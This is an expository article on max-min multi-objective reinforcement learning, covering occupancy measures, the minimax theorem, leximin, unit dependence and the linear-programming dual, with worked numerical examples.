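# Max-min multi-objective reinforcement learning with entropy regularisation

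## Reinforcement learning with more than one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. The standard version has a single reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning has a separate reward for each thing the designer cares about, so it needs a rule for judging behaviour when the rewards conflict. Under the max-min rule, the agent looks for the behaviour whose lowest score on any objective is as high as possible. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for spreading choices across different actions, which makes the problem easier to solve.

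Traffic lights show how the conflict arises. At a crossing, the controller can track one waiting time per road. Giving one road a green light stops traffic on the roads that cross it, so beyond some point, shortening the wait on one road lengthens it on another. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* that a designer who wants to be fair to all drivers may prefer to reduce the longest wait rather than the sum of the waits. The sum can be fairly low even when a quiet side road rarely gets a green light.

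Language models raise the same difficulty, since their developers want answers that are both helpful and safe. In their conference slides, Byeon and colleagues imagine a user who asks how to stay awake all night to finish a project. An answer that recommends taking high doses of caffeine pills and skipping meals scores well on helpfulness and badly on safety, while one that recommends calm music and regular breaks does the opposite.

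### States, actions and returns

The usual model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The distribution μ gives the probability of starting in each state. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state, and stochastic otherwise.

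A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. The return is the sum r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rather than an infinite one. Because both the world and the policy can be random, the agent maximises the expected return, or value, written V. With one reward and a given starting distribution, any two policies can be compared, since one's value is higher than, lower than or equal to the other's. The agent also doesn't need to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always among the best, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) recall in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

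### The value vector and how to rank it

A multi-objective Markov decision process changes one ingredient. The reward becomes a list of K numbers, r_1(s, a) to r_K(s, a), one per objective, and so the value of a policy becomes a list as well:

V_k = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_k(s_t, a_t) ], for k = 1, …, K.

The list V = (V_1, …, V_K) is the policy's value vector. At a four-road junction it would hold four numbers, each the negative of a road's expected discounted waiting time, so higher is better.

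Pareto dominance gives only a partial order on value vectors. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Thus (3, 2) dominates (3, 1), but neither of (3, 1) and (1, 2) dominates the other. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, so no objective can rise without another falling. The Pareto front is the set of all such policies, and it is often large.

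To pick one policy from the front, the designer needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns the value vector into one number. The common choice, as *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) notes, is a weighted sum w_1V_1 + … + w_KV_K, usually with non-negative weights that sum to one. The weighting passes through the expectation and the sum over time, so the agent can collapse each reward vector to w_1r_1 + … + w_Kr_K as it arrives and learn with any ordinary single-reward algorithm.

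Converting several rewards into one takes two steps, and Roijers and colleagues argue that either can fail. Someone has to choose the scalarisation, which is hard if prices will change later or if a committee cannot agree on the weights. Then someone has to build a single-reward process whose return matches it, which is hard if the scalarisation is not a weighted sum. Their argument is a reply to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) also criticise what happens in practice, where engineers guess at rewards and penalties, train the agent, look at what it does and guess again. In managing a reservoir, for example, this leaves engineers to settle trade-offs between flood risk and irrigation that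 properly belong to a government.

The minimum, min(V_1, …, V_K), is a scalarisation that is not a weighted sum, so taking the minimum at each step and adding the results can give a different answer from taking the minimum of the totals. Suppose the agent receives rewards of (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, an example Roijers and colleagues use to make the same point about a different non-linear rule. Without discounting, the totals are (3, 3) and their minimum is 3, but the minimum at each step is 0, and these add up to 0. An algorithm that took the minimum at each step would therefore maximise the wrong quantity.

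The designer must also choose whether to average over chance before or after taking the minimum. The max-min objective averages first. If the agent tosses a fair coin between outcomes of (3, 0) and (0, 3), its value vector is (1.5, 1.5), with a minimum of 1.5, although every run gives a return of 0 on one of the two objectives. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the two criteria and observe that a patient, who goes through one course of treatment, has reason to care about the single run. The max-min objective is therefore better suited to a junction that serves the same roads all day than to a decision made once.

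### The occupancy measure

Much of the theory becomes simpler with a change of variables. In place of the policy's action probabilities, consider how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

d(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

This is the occupancy measure. To see what it buys, write out the expectation in the definition of V_k as a sum over the pairs that might occur at each step, then collect the terms that belong to the same pair. The result is

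V_k = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r_k(s, a).

The rewards are fixed numbers, so V_k is linear in d, and doubling the discounted visits to a state-action pair doubles its contribution to each objective. All K objectives share the same d and differ only in their coefficients.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy measure. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the balance equations, one for each state s′:

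Σ_{a′} d(s′, a′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a) d(s, a).

The left side is the total discounted time in s′. The right side is the chance of starting in s′ plus the discounted flow into it. These equations are also linear, and any non-negative d that satisfies them comes from some policy. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives that policy: π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σ_{a′} d(s, a′). In states the policy never reaches, the action probabilities can be chosen freely.

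With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the convex hull of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. So a mixture of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, usually a stochastic one. Because the value vector is linear in d, the achievable value vectors also form a convex set.

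None of this carries over to the policy itself, because V_k need not be concave in π. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove that V_k can fail this test with a small decision process in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. The agent earns a reward r only if it goes right in one state and then up in the next. If it does so with probabilities p and q, the value is pqr. The policies with p = q = 3/4 and p = q = 1/4 have values (9/16)r and (1/16)r, which average (5/16)r. The policy halfway between them, p = q = 1/2, has a value of only (4/16)r.

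Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives exactly (5/16)r. In the averaged measure, the agent reaches the second state half the time, and it reaches that state and goes up 5/16 of the time. The recovered policy therefore has p = 1/2 and q = (5/16)/(1/2) = 5/8. It favours "up" because most of the visits to the second state came from the policy that favoured "up". The difference matters for proofs because many standard theorems about optimisation and games require concavity, so they do not automatically apply to an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly.

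### Entropy, KL divergence and softmax

Three functions of probabilities recur in regularised methods. All logarithms here are natural.

The entropy of a distribution p, H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i, measures how spread out the distribution is. A fair coin has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy of about 0.325, and one that always lands heads has entropy 0. The same formula applies to a vector of non-negative weights that sum to one, even when the weights are not probabilities.

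The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is about 0.368 from the nine-in-ten coin to the fair coin and about 0.511 in the other direction, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. For K outcomes and a uniform reference, it is related to entropy by H(p) = log K − KL(p‖uniform), an identity that Byeon and colleagues use for the weights on the objectives. In the coin example, the entropy of the nine-in-ten coin is 0.693 − 0.368 = 0.325. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalising divergence from equal shares.

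Softmax turns a list of scores x into probabilities proportional to exp(x_i/τ), where the positive number τ is often called the temperature. With scores 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the probabilities are about 0.731 and 0.269. Lowering τ to 0.1 puts nearly all the probability on the higher score, and raising it to 10 makes the probabilities nearly equal, at about 0.525 and 0.475. According to *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017), many writers also use "softmax" for the log-sum-exp function, log Σ_i exp(x_i), which returns a single number a little above the largest score. For scores 1 and 0, that number is about 1.313. The softmax probabilities are the gradient of the log-sum-exp function, meaning its rate of change with respect to each score.

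### Zero-sum games and saddle points

A two-player zero-sum game has a single payoff f(x, y). One player chooses x to make it large and the other chooses y to make it small, so whatever one gains the other loses. A saddle point is a pair (x₀, y₀) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

f(x, y₀) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ f(x₀, y), for every x and every y.

In a zero-sum game, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium, the general term for a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

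A saddle point does not always exist. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the maximiser wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If each player must choose one side, there is no saddle point, because the loser always wants to switch. The payoff then depends on the order of play, and the maximiser gets −1 if it shows its coin first and 1 if it shows second. If the players may randomise, there is a saddle point where both toss fair coins. The expected payoff is 0, and it no longer matters who announces a strategy first.

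In max-min reinforcement learning, the agent chooses a policy to maximise the weighted value Σ_k w_kV_k, and an adversary, or weight player, chooses the weight vector w to minimise it. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The adversary is a device for solving the problem and need not correspond to a real rival at the junction or in the conversation.

### The two-action example

The smallest case in which objectives conflict has one state, one decision and two objectives. Action A gives rewards (4, 0) and action B gives (0, 1). The process then ends, so discounting has no effect.

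A policy is just the probability p of choosing A. The occupancy measure is equally simple, with p on A and 1 − p on B, and the value vector is

V = p(4, 0) + (1 − p)(0, 1) = (4p, 1 − p).

| Probability of A | V_1 | V_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

The achievable value vectors form the line segment from (0, 1) to (4, 0), on which V_1/4 + V_2 = 1. The two deterministic policies give the endpoints, and every point between them requires a randomised policy. Giving up one unit on the second objective gains four on the first. Every point on the segment is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality alone cannot determine which value of p the agent should choose.

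## What the max-min objective asks for

The max-min objective picks the policy whose lowest value is as high as possible:

max_π min_k V_k(π).

Here V_k(π) is policy π's value on objective k. The max-min objective scores a policy only by its lowest value, so the value vectors (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 50) tie, and both beat (0.7, 50).

In the two-action example, a policy that chooses A with probability p has the value vector (4p, 1 − p). The first value rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller value is highest when the two are equal. Setting 4p = 1 − p gives p = 1/5, and both values are then 0.8. Always choosing A or always choosing B leaves one objective at 0.

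The max-min policy gives four-fifths of its probability to B, the action with the smaller payoff. Because A's payoff is larger, the first objective reaches 0.8 with little use of A, while the second needs much more of B to reach the same value. The two values sum to only 1.6, compared with 4 for a policy that always chooses A. An agent that maximised the equal-weight average would always choose A.

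### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The two-action example shows that the single-reward guarantee of an optimal deterministic policy does not extend to the max-min objective.

When an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, alternating between actions on a fixed schedule can give much of the benefit of choosing at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White in which an agent in a single state repeatedly picks one of three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always picking the third action gives a return of (10, 10), the best minimum for an agent that must pick the same action every time. Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), with the first objective slightly ahead because its reward comes first and later rewards are discounted. Choosing between those two actions with a fair coin toss at every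 step gives (15, 15), which Park and colleagues derive as the max-min solution.

Rotation across whole episodes also works if only the totals matter. In the two-action example, playing A once and B four times yields totals of (4, 4), or 0.8 per episode on each objective. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two ways of scoring performance during learning. One adds up the minimum from each episode, which gives this rotation 0, and the other takes the minimum of the totals, which gives it 4.

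Neither kind of rotation is possible if the agent chooses only once. There may also be reasons not to randomise. Roijers and colleagues suggest, for example, that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. In the two-action example, ruling out randomisation lowers the best attainable minimum from 0.8 to 0, and the objective then ranks A and B equally.

### Average returns and single outcomes

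Write G_k for the return on objective k in a single run, so that V_k = E[G_k]. The minimum can go outside or inside the expectation:

min_k E[G_k] or E[min_k G_k].

The max-min objective averages each objective's return over runs, then takes the lowest average. The outcome version finds the lowest return in each run and averages those. Researchers call the general form of the first criterion "scalarised expected returns" and that of the second "expected scalarised returns".

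Every run of the two-action example ends with (4, 0) or (0, 1), so the lower return is always 0. Every policy therefore scores 0 on the outcome version, including both the max-min policy and one that always chooses A.

The outcome version can never exceed the max-min objective. In any run, the lowest return is no higher than the return on objective k, whichever k one picks. Taking expectations gives E[min_j G_j] ≤ E[G_k] for every k. Since this holds for every k, it holds for the k with the lowest expected return:

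E[min_k G_k] ≤ min_k E[G_k].

This follows from Jensen's inequality because the minimum is a concave function. The two sides are equal only if the same objective is lowest, or tied for lowest, in essentially every run.

An algorithm that maximises the left side raises a lower bound on the right side, but it may find a different policy. Suppose an agent chooses once among White's three actions. The third action is best under the outcome version, since it guarantees a minimum of 1, but a coin toss between the first two is best under the max-min objective, with expected returns of (1.5, 1.5).

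Published methods differ on this point, although many of them describe their aim as fairness. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the expected welfare of each run, using a welfare function that turns the list of returns into one number. Byeon and colleagues classify GGF-DQN (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) the same way. The related method GGF-PPO instead updates the policy on whichever objective currently has the lowest value. The methods of Park and colleagues, Byeon and colleagues, and *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* aim directly to maximise the minimum of the expected returns. Byeon and colleagues' traffic-light comparison scores every method by the minimum of the average returns, a criterion GGF-DQN was not designed to maximise.

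The choice between the criteria resembles an older dispute in welfare economics. John Harsanyi argued that society should rank options by the sum or average of people's expected utilities. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected with a case in which two people want a good that only one can have. Giving it to the first person for certain and tossing a fair coin for it have the same total expected utility, but Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives the second person a chance. The max-min objective also ranks the coin toss higher, because the expected utilities change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), raising the minimum from 0 to 0.5. Taking the minimum within each outcome instead would rank the two options equally, since one person gets nothing either way. Maximising the minimum expected return therefore protects each objective's expected return, but does not guarantee that the returns in any particular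 run will be even.

A busy junction suits the max-min objective and a single course of treatment suits the outcome version, but Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that one problem can call for several criteria at once. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks that involve toxic substances. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, a moderate dose can do harm if it builds up over a month, and small doses can do harm over years. The max-min objective, with each worker's exposure as an objective, would address only the long-run harm, because a schedule that evens out long-run averages could still give one worker a dangerous dose in a single day.

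### Policies that must keep seeing their rewards

Vamplew and Foale (2026) argue in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that the outcome version has a practical drawback that researchers had overlooked. To even out the returns within a run, the agent has to know which objective is behind. In their two-step example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that remembers the first reward can pick the other one and finish every run with (4, 4), for a score of 4. An agent that sees only the current state will choose wrongly half the time, finish those runs with a minimum of 0, and score 2 on average.

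The usual solution is to add the discounted sum of past rewards to the state. The agent then needs a reward signal for as long as it operates, even after it has stopped learning. This signal is easy to supply in a video game or online trading. It is harder to supply for a robot that learned to fold clothes or handle liquids in a laboratory where thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers measured its success. An ordinary single-reward agent could operate without that equipment after training. Vamplew and Foale note some exceptions, such as fully deterministic environments, where the agent always reaches a given state with the same past rewards.

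Vamplew and Foale propose training a model to predict the missing rewards, but the agent can't simply start using it at deployment. In the example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent couldn't tell which objective is behind. Suppose the agent could also have taken a safe route that always gives (3, 3). The risky route scores 4 against the safe route's 3 if the agent sees the real rewards, but only 2 if it sees predicted ones. They therefore advise training the agent on predicted rewards from the start if the real ones will not be available later.

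The max-min objective largely avoids this problem. In the two-step example, an agent with no memory can toss a fair coin at the second step. Its expected return is (2, 2) from the first step plus (2, 2) from the second, so its minimum is 4, the same as for the agent with a memory. However, half of its runs end at (8, 0) or (0, 8).

This works in general because even a policy with a memory has an occupancy measure that satisfies the balance equations. Some memoryless policy, perhaps a randomised one, therefore visits each state-action pair just as often and earns the same expected returns. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) proves that a policy that uses past rewards can be at least as fair as any that does not. For expected returns, any advantage disappears once the memoryless policy may randomise.

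### The equaliser rule and low ceilings

In the two-action example, the max-min policy gives both objectives the same value. This is a case of what Park and colleagues call the equaliser rule. If some Pareto-optimal policy gives every objective the same value, the max-min solution does too.

To prove this, suppose a Pareto optimal policy has the value vector (c, …, c). A policy with a minimum above c would be better on every objective, which contradicts Pareto optimality, so c is the highest possible minimum. If another policy with a minimum of c had any value above c, it would dominate (c, …, c), which is also a contradiction. So every max-min policy gives exactly c on every objective.

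The condition fails when one objective has a low maximum. Park and colleagues test their algorithm in Four-Room, a maze with one item of the first type and three of the second, where the two objectives count the items collected of each type. An agent that collects everything gets (1, 3), which beats every other result, so the only Pareto optimal point is unequal. The minimum cannot exceed 1, and an agent reaches 1 by collecting the first item and any one of the others, so (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) all tie under the max-min objective. The algorithm achieved (0.96, 2.88), close to the best possible point, but the max-min objective doesn't explain the second number, since (0.96, 0.96) would have scored just as well.

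An objective with a low ceiling can also hide conflicts between the others. If the two-action example gains a third objective that receives 0.5 whichever action the agent takes, the minimum is 0.5 for every p between 1/8 and 1/2. The value vector is (0.5, 0.875, 0.5) at p = 1/8 and (2, 0.5, 0.5) at p = 1/2. These are very different compromises, but the max-min criterion ranks them equally. If the third objective always receives 0 instead, every policy ties, including the one that always chooses A. Adding an objective that the agent cannot influence may thus remove the protection for all the others. At a junction, a road blocked by an accident could have this effect.

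### Ties, Pareto optimality and leximin

The Four-Room ties show that a max-min policy need not be Pareto optimal, because (1, 1) has the highest possible minimum even though (1, 3) dominates it. Byeon and colleagues say in their introduction that a policy that maximises any non-decreasing utility function is Pareto optimal, which is too strong for the minimum. Roijers and colleagues distinguish *strictly* increasing scalarisations from those that are only non-decreasing. A strictly increasing scalarisation goes up whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, so its best policies are Pareto optimal. The minimum does not meet this condition, because it can stay the same when an objective improves.

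Every max-min policy is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on every objective, since such a policy would have a higher minimum. At least one max-min policy is also fully Pareto optimal. If we choose the max-min policy with the highest sum of values, any policy that dominated it would have at least as high a minimum and a higher sum, so no such policy can exist.

A simple repair is to maximise min_k V_k + ε Σ_k V_k with a small positive ε. Roijers and colleagues describe a term of this kind in the Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far each objective falls short of an optimistic target. The extra sum makes the rule strictly increasing. It also lets a large gain on one objective outweigh a loss on the worst, so the size of ε matters. In the two-action example, the solution stays at p = 1/5 while ε is below 1/3. Above 1/3 it jumps to p = 1, and the second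 objective's value falls to zero.

Leximin breaks ties without allowing any such trade. It maximises the lowest value, then the second lowest among the policies that remain, and so on. To compare two vectors, it sorts each from lowest to highest and prefers the one with the higher value at the first place where they differ. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) gives an example of the sorting, in which (1, 4, 7, 1) becomes (1, 1, 4, 7), and applies leximin to expected utilities, just as the max-min objective uses expected values. In Four-Room, leximin prefers (1, 3) to (1, 1). In the example with the third objective fixed at 0.5, it then maximises the lower of 4p and 1 − p, which gives p = 1/5 again. Any leximin solution is Pareto optimal, because raising one value without lowering another always gives a vector that leximin prefers.

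Computing a leximin solution requires solving a series of optimisation problems. The basic algorithm in *Leximin Approximation* (2023) maximises the lowest value and records the result. It then maximises the second lowest while keeping the lowest at or above its recorded level, and continues through all K values. In reinforcement learning, each stage could require another round of training.

Small errors are a more serious problem. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) warns that if the stages are solved only approximately, the answer can be far from the true solution however small the error. Given a choice between (1, 1) and (0.999, 100), leximin picks the first, but a solver that sets the first-stage target 0.001 too low will admit the second and then choose it. Deep reinforcement learning estimates values with much larger errors than that, so exact leximin is more useful as a definition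 of what the designer wants than as a training procedure. Many people would also prefer the second option, which is a reason to doubt whether strict priority for the worst objective is always desirable.

### Dependence on units

The minimum compares the objectives' values directly, so the optimal policy depends on the units the designer chooses. Suppose the first objective in the two-action example is now recorded in units half as large, so that A gives (8, 0). Because the first objective's numbers have doubled, the values are now equal when 8p = 1 − p, and the probability of A falls from 1/5 to 1/9. In the original units, the first objective drops from 0.8 to 4/9, and the second rises from 0.8 to 8/9.

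The best policy under max-min also depends on where each objective's zero point is set. Adding 1 to the first objective's value for every policy makes the vector (4p + 1, 1 − p), and the best p is then 0. A weighted sum also depends on the scale of each objective, but adding a constant to one objective doesn't change which policy is best, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount.

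The usual remedy is to normalise each objective by subtracting its lowest attainable value and dividing by its range, so that it runs from 0 to 1. In the example this gives (p, 1 − p), so the max-min solution is p = 1/2, with values (2, 0.5) in the original units. The designer has to know both ends of each range and accept that going from worst to best matters equally for every objective. The worst value may come from a policy that no one would use, such as one that never gives a road a green light.

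Weighted max-min leaves the comparison to the designer, who chooses a positive factor α_k for each objective and maximises the lowest α_kV_k. Where the equaliser rule applies, the solution satisfies α_1V_1 = α_2V_2 = …, and Park and colleagues point out that varying the factors traces out the Pareto front. Choosing the factors assumes that someone can say how much of one objective is worth a given amount of another. The factors are also easy to misread, because their effect depends on the sign of the values. If the values are positive, a larger factor makes an objective look better off and so lowers its priority, as the doubling did. The effect is reversed for negative values, such as those for waiting times.

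Another approach compares each objective with its own best attainable value, V_k*. The regret on objective k is V_k* − V_k, and the agent minimises the largest regret. In the example the best values are 4 and 1, so the regrets are 4 − 4p and p. They are equal at p = 4/5, with values of (3.2, 0.2), which is nearly the reverse of the max-min solution. Regret doesn't depend on the zero point. It also handles objectives that the agent can't influence, since an objective stuck at 0.5 has a best value of 0.5 and a regret of 0. But the solution still depends on scale. Doubling the first objective moves p from 4/5 to 8/9, this time in that objective's favour, because its shortfalls are now numerically larger. Using regret assumes that one unit of shortfall is equally bad on every objective.

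Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show that this assumption can fail badly. They study prediction rather than reinforcement learning, with groups of people in place of objectives. In data from North Dakota, age is much more useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers than of white workers. Compared with ignoring age and predicting the average, a good model can therefore remove about ten times as much error for the non-white group. Minimising the largest regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but made predictions for white workers worse than this baseline by 74% of their possible improvement. This happened because even a large relative loss for the white group was a small regret in absolute terms. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor, the possible improvement differed by more than a factor of two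 between the two groups being compared in 26% of cases.

Han and colleagues propose maximising the lowest *relative improvement* instead:

(V_k − b_k)/(V_k* − b_k),

where b_k is the value under some baseline policy. This is the fraction of the possible gain that each objective receives. Changing an objective's units or zero point affects the top and bottom alike and cancels out. In North Dakota, both groups received 57%. The rule matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, in which parties who would otherwise fall back on the baseline agree to equal shares of their possible gains. If the baseline is itself an available policy, no objective ends up below it. With more than two objectives, ties can still admit dominated solutions, and Han and colleagues use leximin to remove them.

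| Rule | Probability of A | Values, original units | Probability of A after doubling the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 1/5 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1/9 |
| Largest regret | 4/5 | (3.2, 0.2) | 8/9 |
| Relative improvement, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | (2, 0.5) | 1/2 |

Relative improvement assumes that equal fractions of the possible gain are equally valuable, and its result depends on the baseline. It is undefined if the baseline already achieves the best value for an objective, as the policy of always choosing B does for the second objective here. It is also undefined for an objective that the agent cannot influence, so the designer must leave such an objective out. If the possible gain is small but not zero, dividing by it magnifies estimation errors, and the error bound that Han and colleagues prove grows in inverse proportion to the smallest such gain. In reinforcement learning, the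 best values would normally come from training a separate agent on each objective. If one of those agents learns poorly, the estimate of V_k* will be too low, and both regret and relative improvement will make a policy look better on that objective than it is.

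## Why an adversary chooses the weights

An agent can merge its rewards into one and use an ordinary algorithm only if the scalarisation is a weighted sum, and the minimum is not one. It is, however, the lowest of all the weighted sums:

min_k V_k = min_w Σ_k w_kV_k,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A weighted average is never below the smallest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is there. At p = 0.5 in the two-action example, the value vector is (2, 0.5). Equal weights give 1.25, and the weights (0, 1) give the minimum, 0.5. Byeon and colleagues note that the minimising weights are not unique when objectives tie. At p = 0.2, both values are 0.8, so every weight vector gives 0.8.

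The max-min objective therefore becomes

max_π min_w Σ_k w_kV_k(π).

The max-min problem is a zero-sum game in which the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the weights. This order doesn't make the problem easier, because the adversary just puts all the weight on the worst objective. If the adversary instead commits to w first, the agent faces the single reward w_1r_1 + … + w_Kr_K, which any standard algorithm can maximise. Reversing the order is valid only if it doesn't change the payoff.

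### Why the order of play does not matter

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value. The two values differ if the agent in the two-action example must pick A or B without randomising. If the agent moves first, the adversary puts all the weight on the objective that gets 0, so the agent gets 0. If the adversary moves first, the agent gets the larger of 4w_1 and w_2, which is at least 0.8. Randomising closes this gap, because an agent that plays A with probability 0.2 gets 0.8 even when it moves first.

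The general result is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928) proved for two-player zero-sum games in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*. The version needed here requires that each player choose from a closed, bounded, convex set and that the payoff be linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.

Occupancy measures meet both conditions. In terms of d, the payoff is

f(d, w) = Σ_k w_k Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r_k(s, a).

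With w held constant this is linear in d, and with d held constant it is linear in w. The weight vectors form a closed, bounded, convex set. So do the occupancy measures, which make up a polytope and whose entries always sum to 1/(1 − γ). Hence

max_d min_w f(d, w) = min_w max_d f(d, w).

Every policy has an occupancy measure, and every occupancy measure comes from a policy with the same values, so the equality also holds with π in place of d.

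Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, prove the minimax theorem by a method that also solves the game. Applied to this game, the method runs for T rounds. In round t the agent plays a best reply d_t to the current weights w_t, and the adversary then shifts weight towards the objectives that did badly. The rule for this shift, known as multiplicative weights, guarantees that the adversary's average payoff over the T rounds is at most δ_T worse than it would have been with the best single weight vector chosen in hindsight. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, δ_T = √(2 log K/T) + (log K)/T, which is about 0.04 for two objectives and 1,000 rounds.

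Write L(w) for max_d f(d, w), the best the agent can do against w, and write d̄ and w̄ for the averages over the rounds. Then

min_w L(w) ≤ L(w̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t L(w_t) = (1/T) Σ_t f(d_t, w_t) ≤ min_w f(d̄, w) + δ_T ≤ max_d min_w f(d, w) + δ_T.

The second step holds because the agent does at least as well replying to each w_t separately as replying once to their average. The fourth step is the hindsight guarantee. As T grows, δ_T goes to zero, so the min-max value cannot exceed the max-min value, and the two are equal. The chain also shows that d̄ is nearly optimal, but it does not show this for the last policy, d_T.

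### Why the proof needs occupancy measures

The same argument fails if the agent's choice is the policy itself. The payoff is still linear in w, but it need not be concave in π, as the "right, then up" example of Agarwal and colleagues showed. Byeon and colleagues point out that the minimax theorem therefore does not apply directly. The equality still holds for policies, but only because the agent can reach every point of the polytope.

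The order in which the agent and the adversary choose can matter if the agent's policy is restricted. Suppose an agent moves left or right twice, without discounting, and earns (1, 0) for two lefts, (0, 1) for two rights and nothing otherwise. With a free choice of policy, it can toss a coin for the first move and then repeat that move, for a value vector of (1/2, 1/2). If it must instead go left with the same probability x in every state, its value vector is (x², (1 − x)²), and the best minimum is 1/4, at x = 1/2. But if the adversary chooses the weights first, this restricted agent can always go in the direction with the larger weight and get a weighted return of at least 1/2. A neural network also shares parameters between states, though less crudely, so the max-min and min-max values are equal for it only as far as it can represent the full range of policies.

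### The linear program and its dual

With finitely many states and actions, the max-min problem is a linear program: a linear quantity to maximise under linear constraints. Park and colleagues introduce an extra variable c, a floor under all the values, and push it as high as it will go:

maximise c over c and d ≥ 0, subject to

Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r_k(s, a) ≥ c for each objective k,

and the balance equations for each state.

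Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. To find it, attach a multiplier w_k ≥ 0 to each floor constraint and a multiplier v(s) to each balance equation, add the constraints to the objective, and collect terms:

c(1 − Σ_k w_k) + Σ_s μ(s)v(s) + Σ_{s,a} d(s, a)[Σ_k w_kr_k(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)v(s′) − v(s)].

The variable c can be any number, so the maximum over c is infinite unless the weights sum to one. The entries of d can be any non-negative numbers, so the maximum over d is infinite unless every square bracket is zero or negative. Under these two conditions only the middle term remains, and the dual is:

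minimise Σ_s μ(s)v(s) over w and v, subject to

v(s) ≥ Σ_k w_kr_k(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)v(s′) for every s and a,

with w non-negative and summing to one.

For any given w, this is a textbook linear program for ordinary reinforcement learning. The number v(s) must be at least what any action in s can deliver, and the smallest numbers that satisfy this are the optimal values for the reward weighted by w. Their average over starting states is L(w). The dual thus amounts to

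min_w L(w), where L(w) = max_π Σ_k w_kV_k(π).

This is the game with the adversary moving first. The two programs have equal values, which gives a second proof that the order of moves does not matter. A standard solver can solve either program, but it needs the rewards and transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know.

In the two-action example, L(w) is the larger of 4w_1 and w_2.

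| w_1 | w_2 | Weighted reward for A | Weighted reward for B | L(w) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | A |

The minimum is at w = (0.2, 0.8), where L(w) = 0.8, the value the max-min policy achieves. The first weight equals the probability of A only by coincidence. If B paid (1, 2) instead, the max-min policy would still choose A with probability 1/5, but the first weight would be 2/5.

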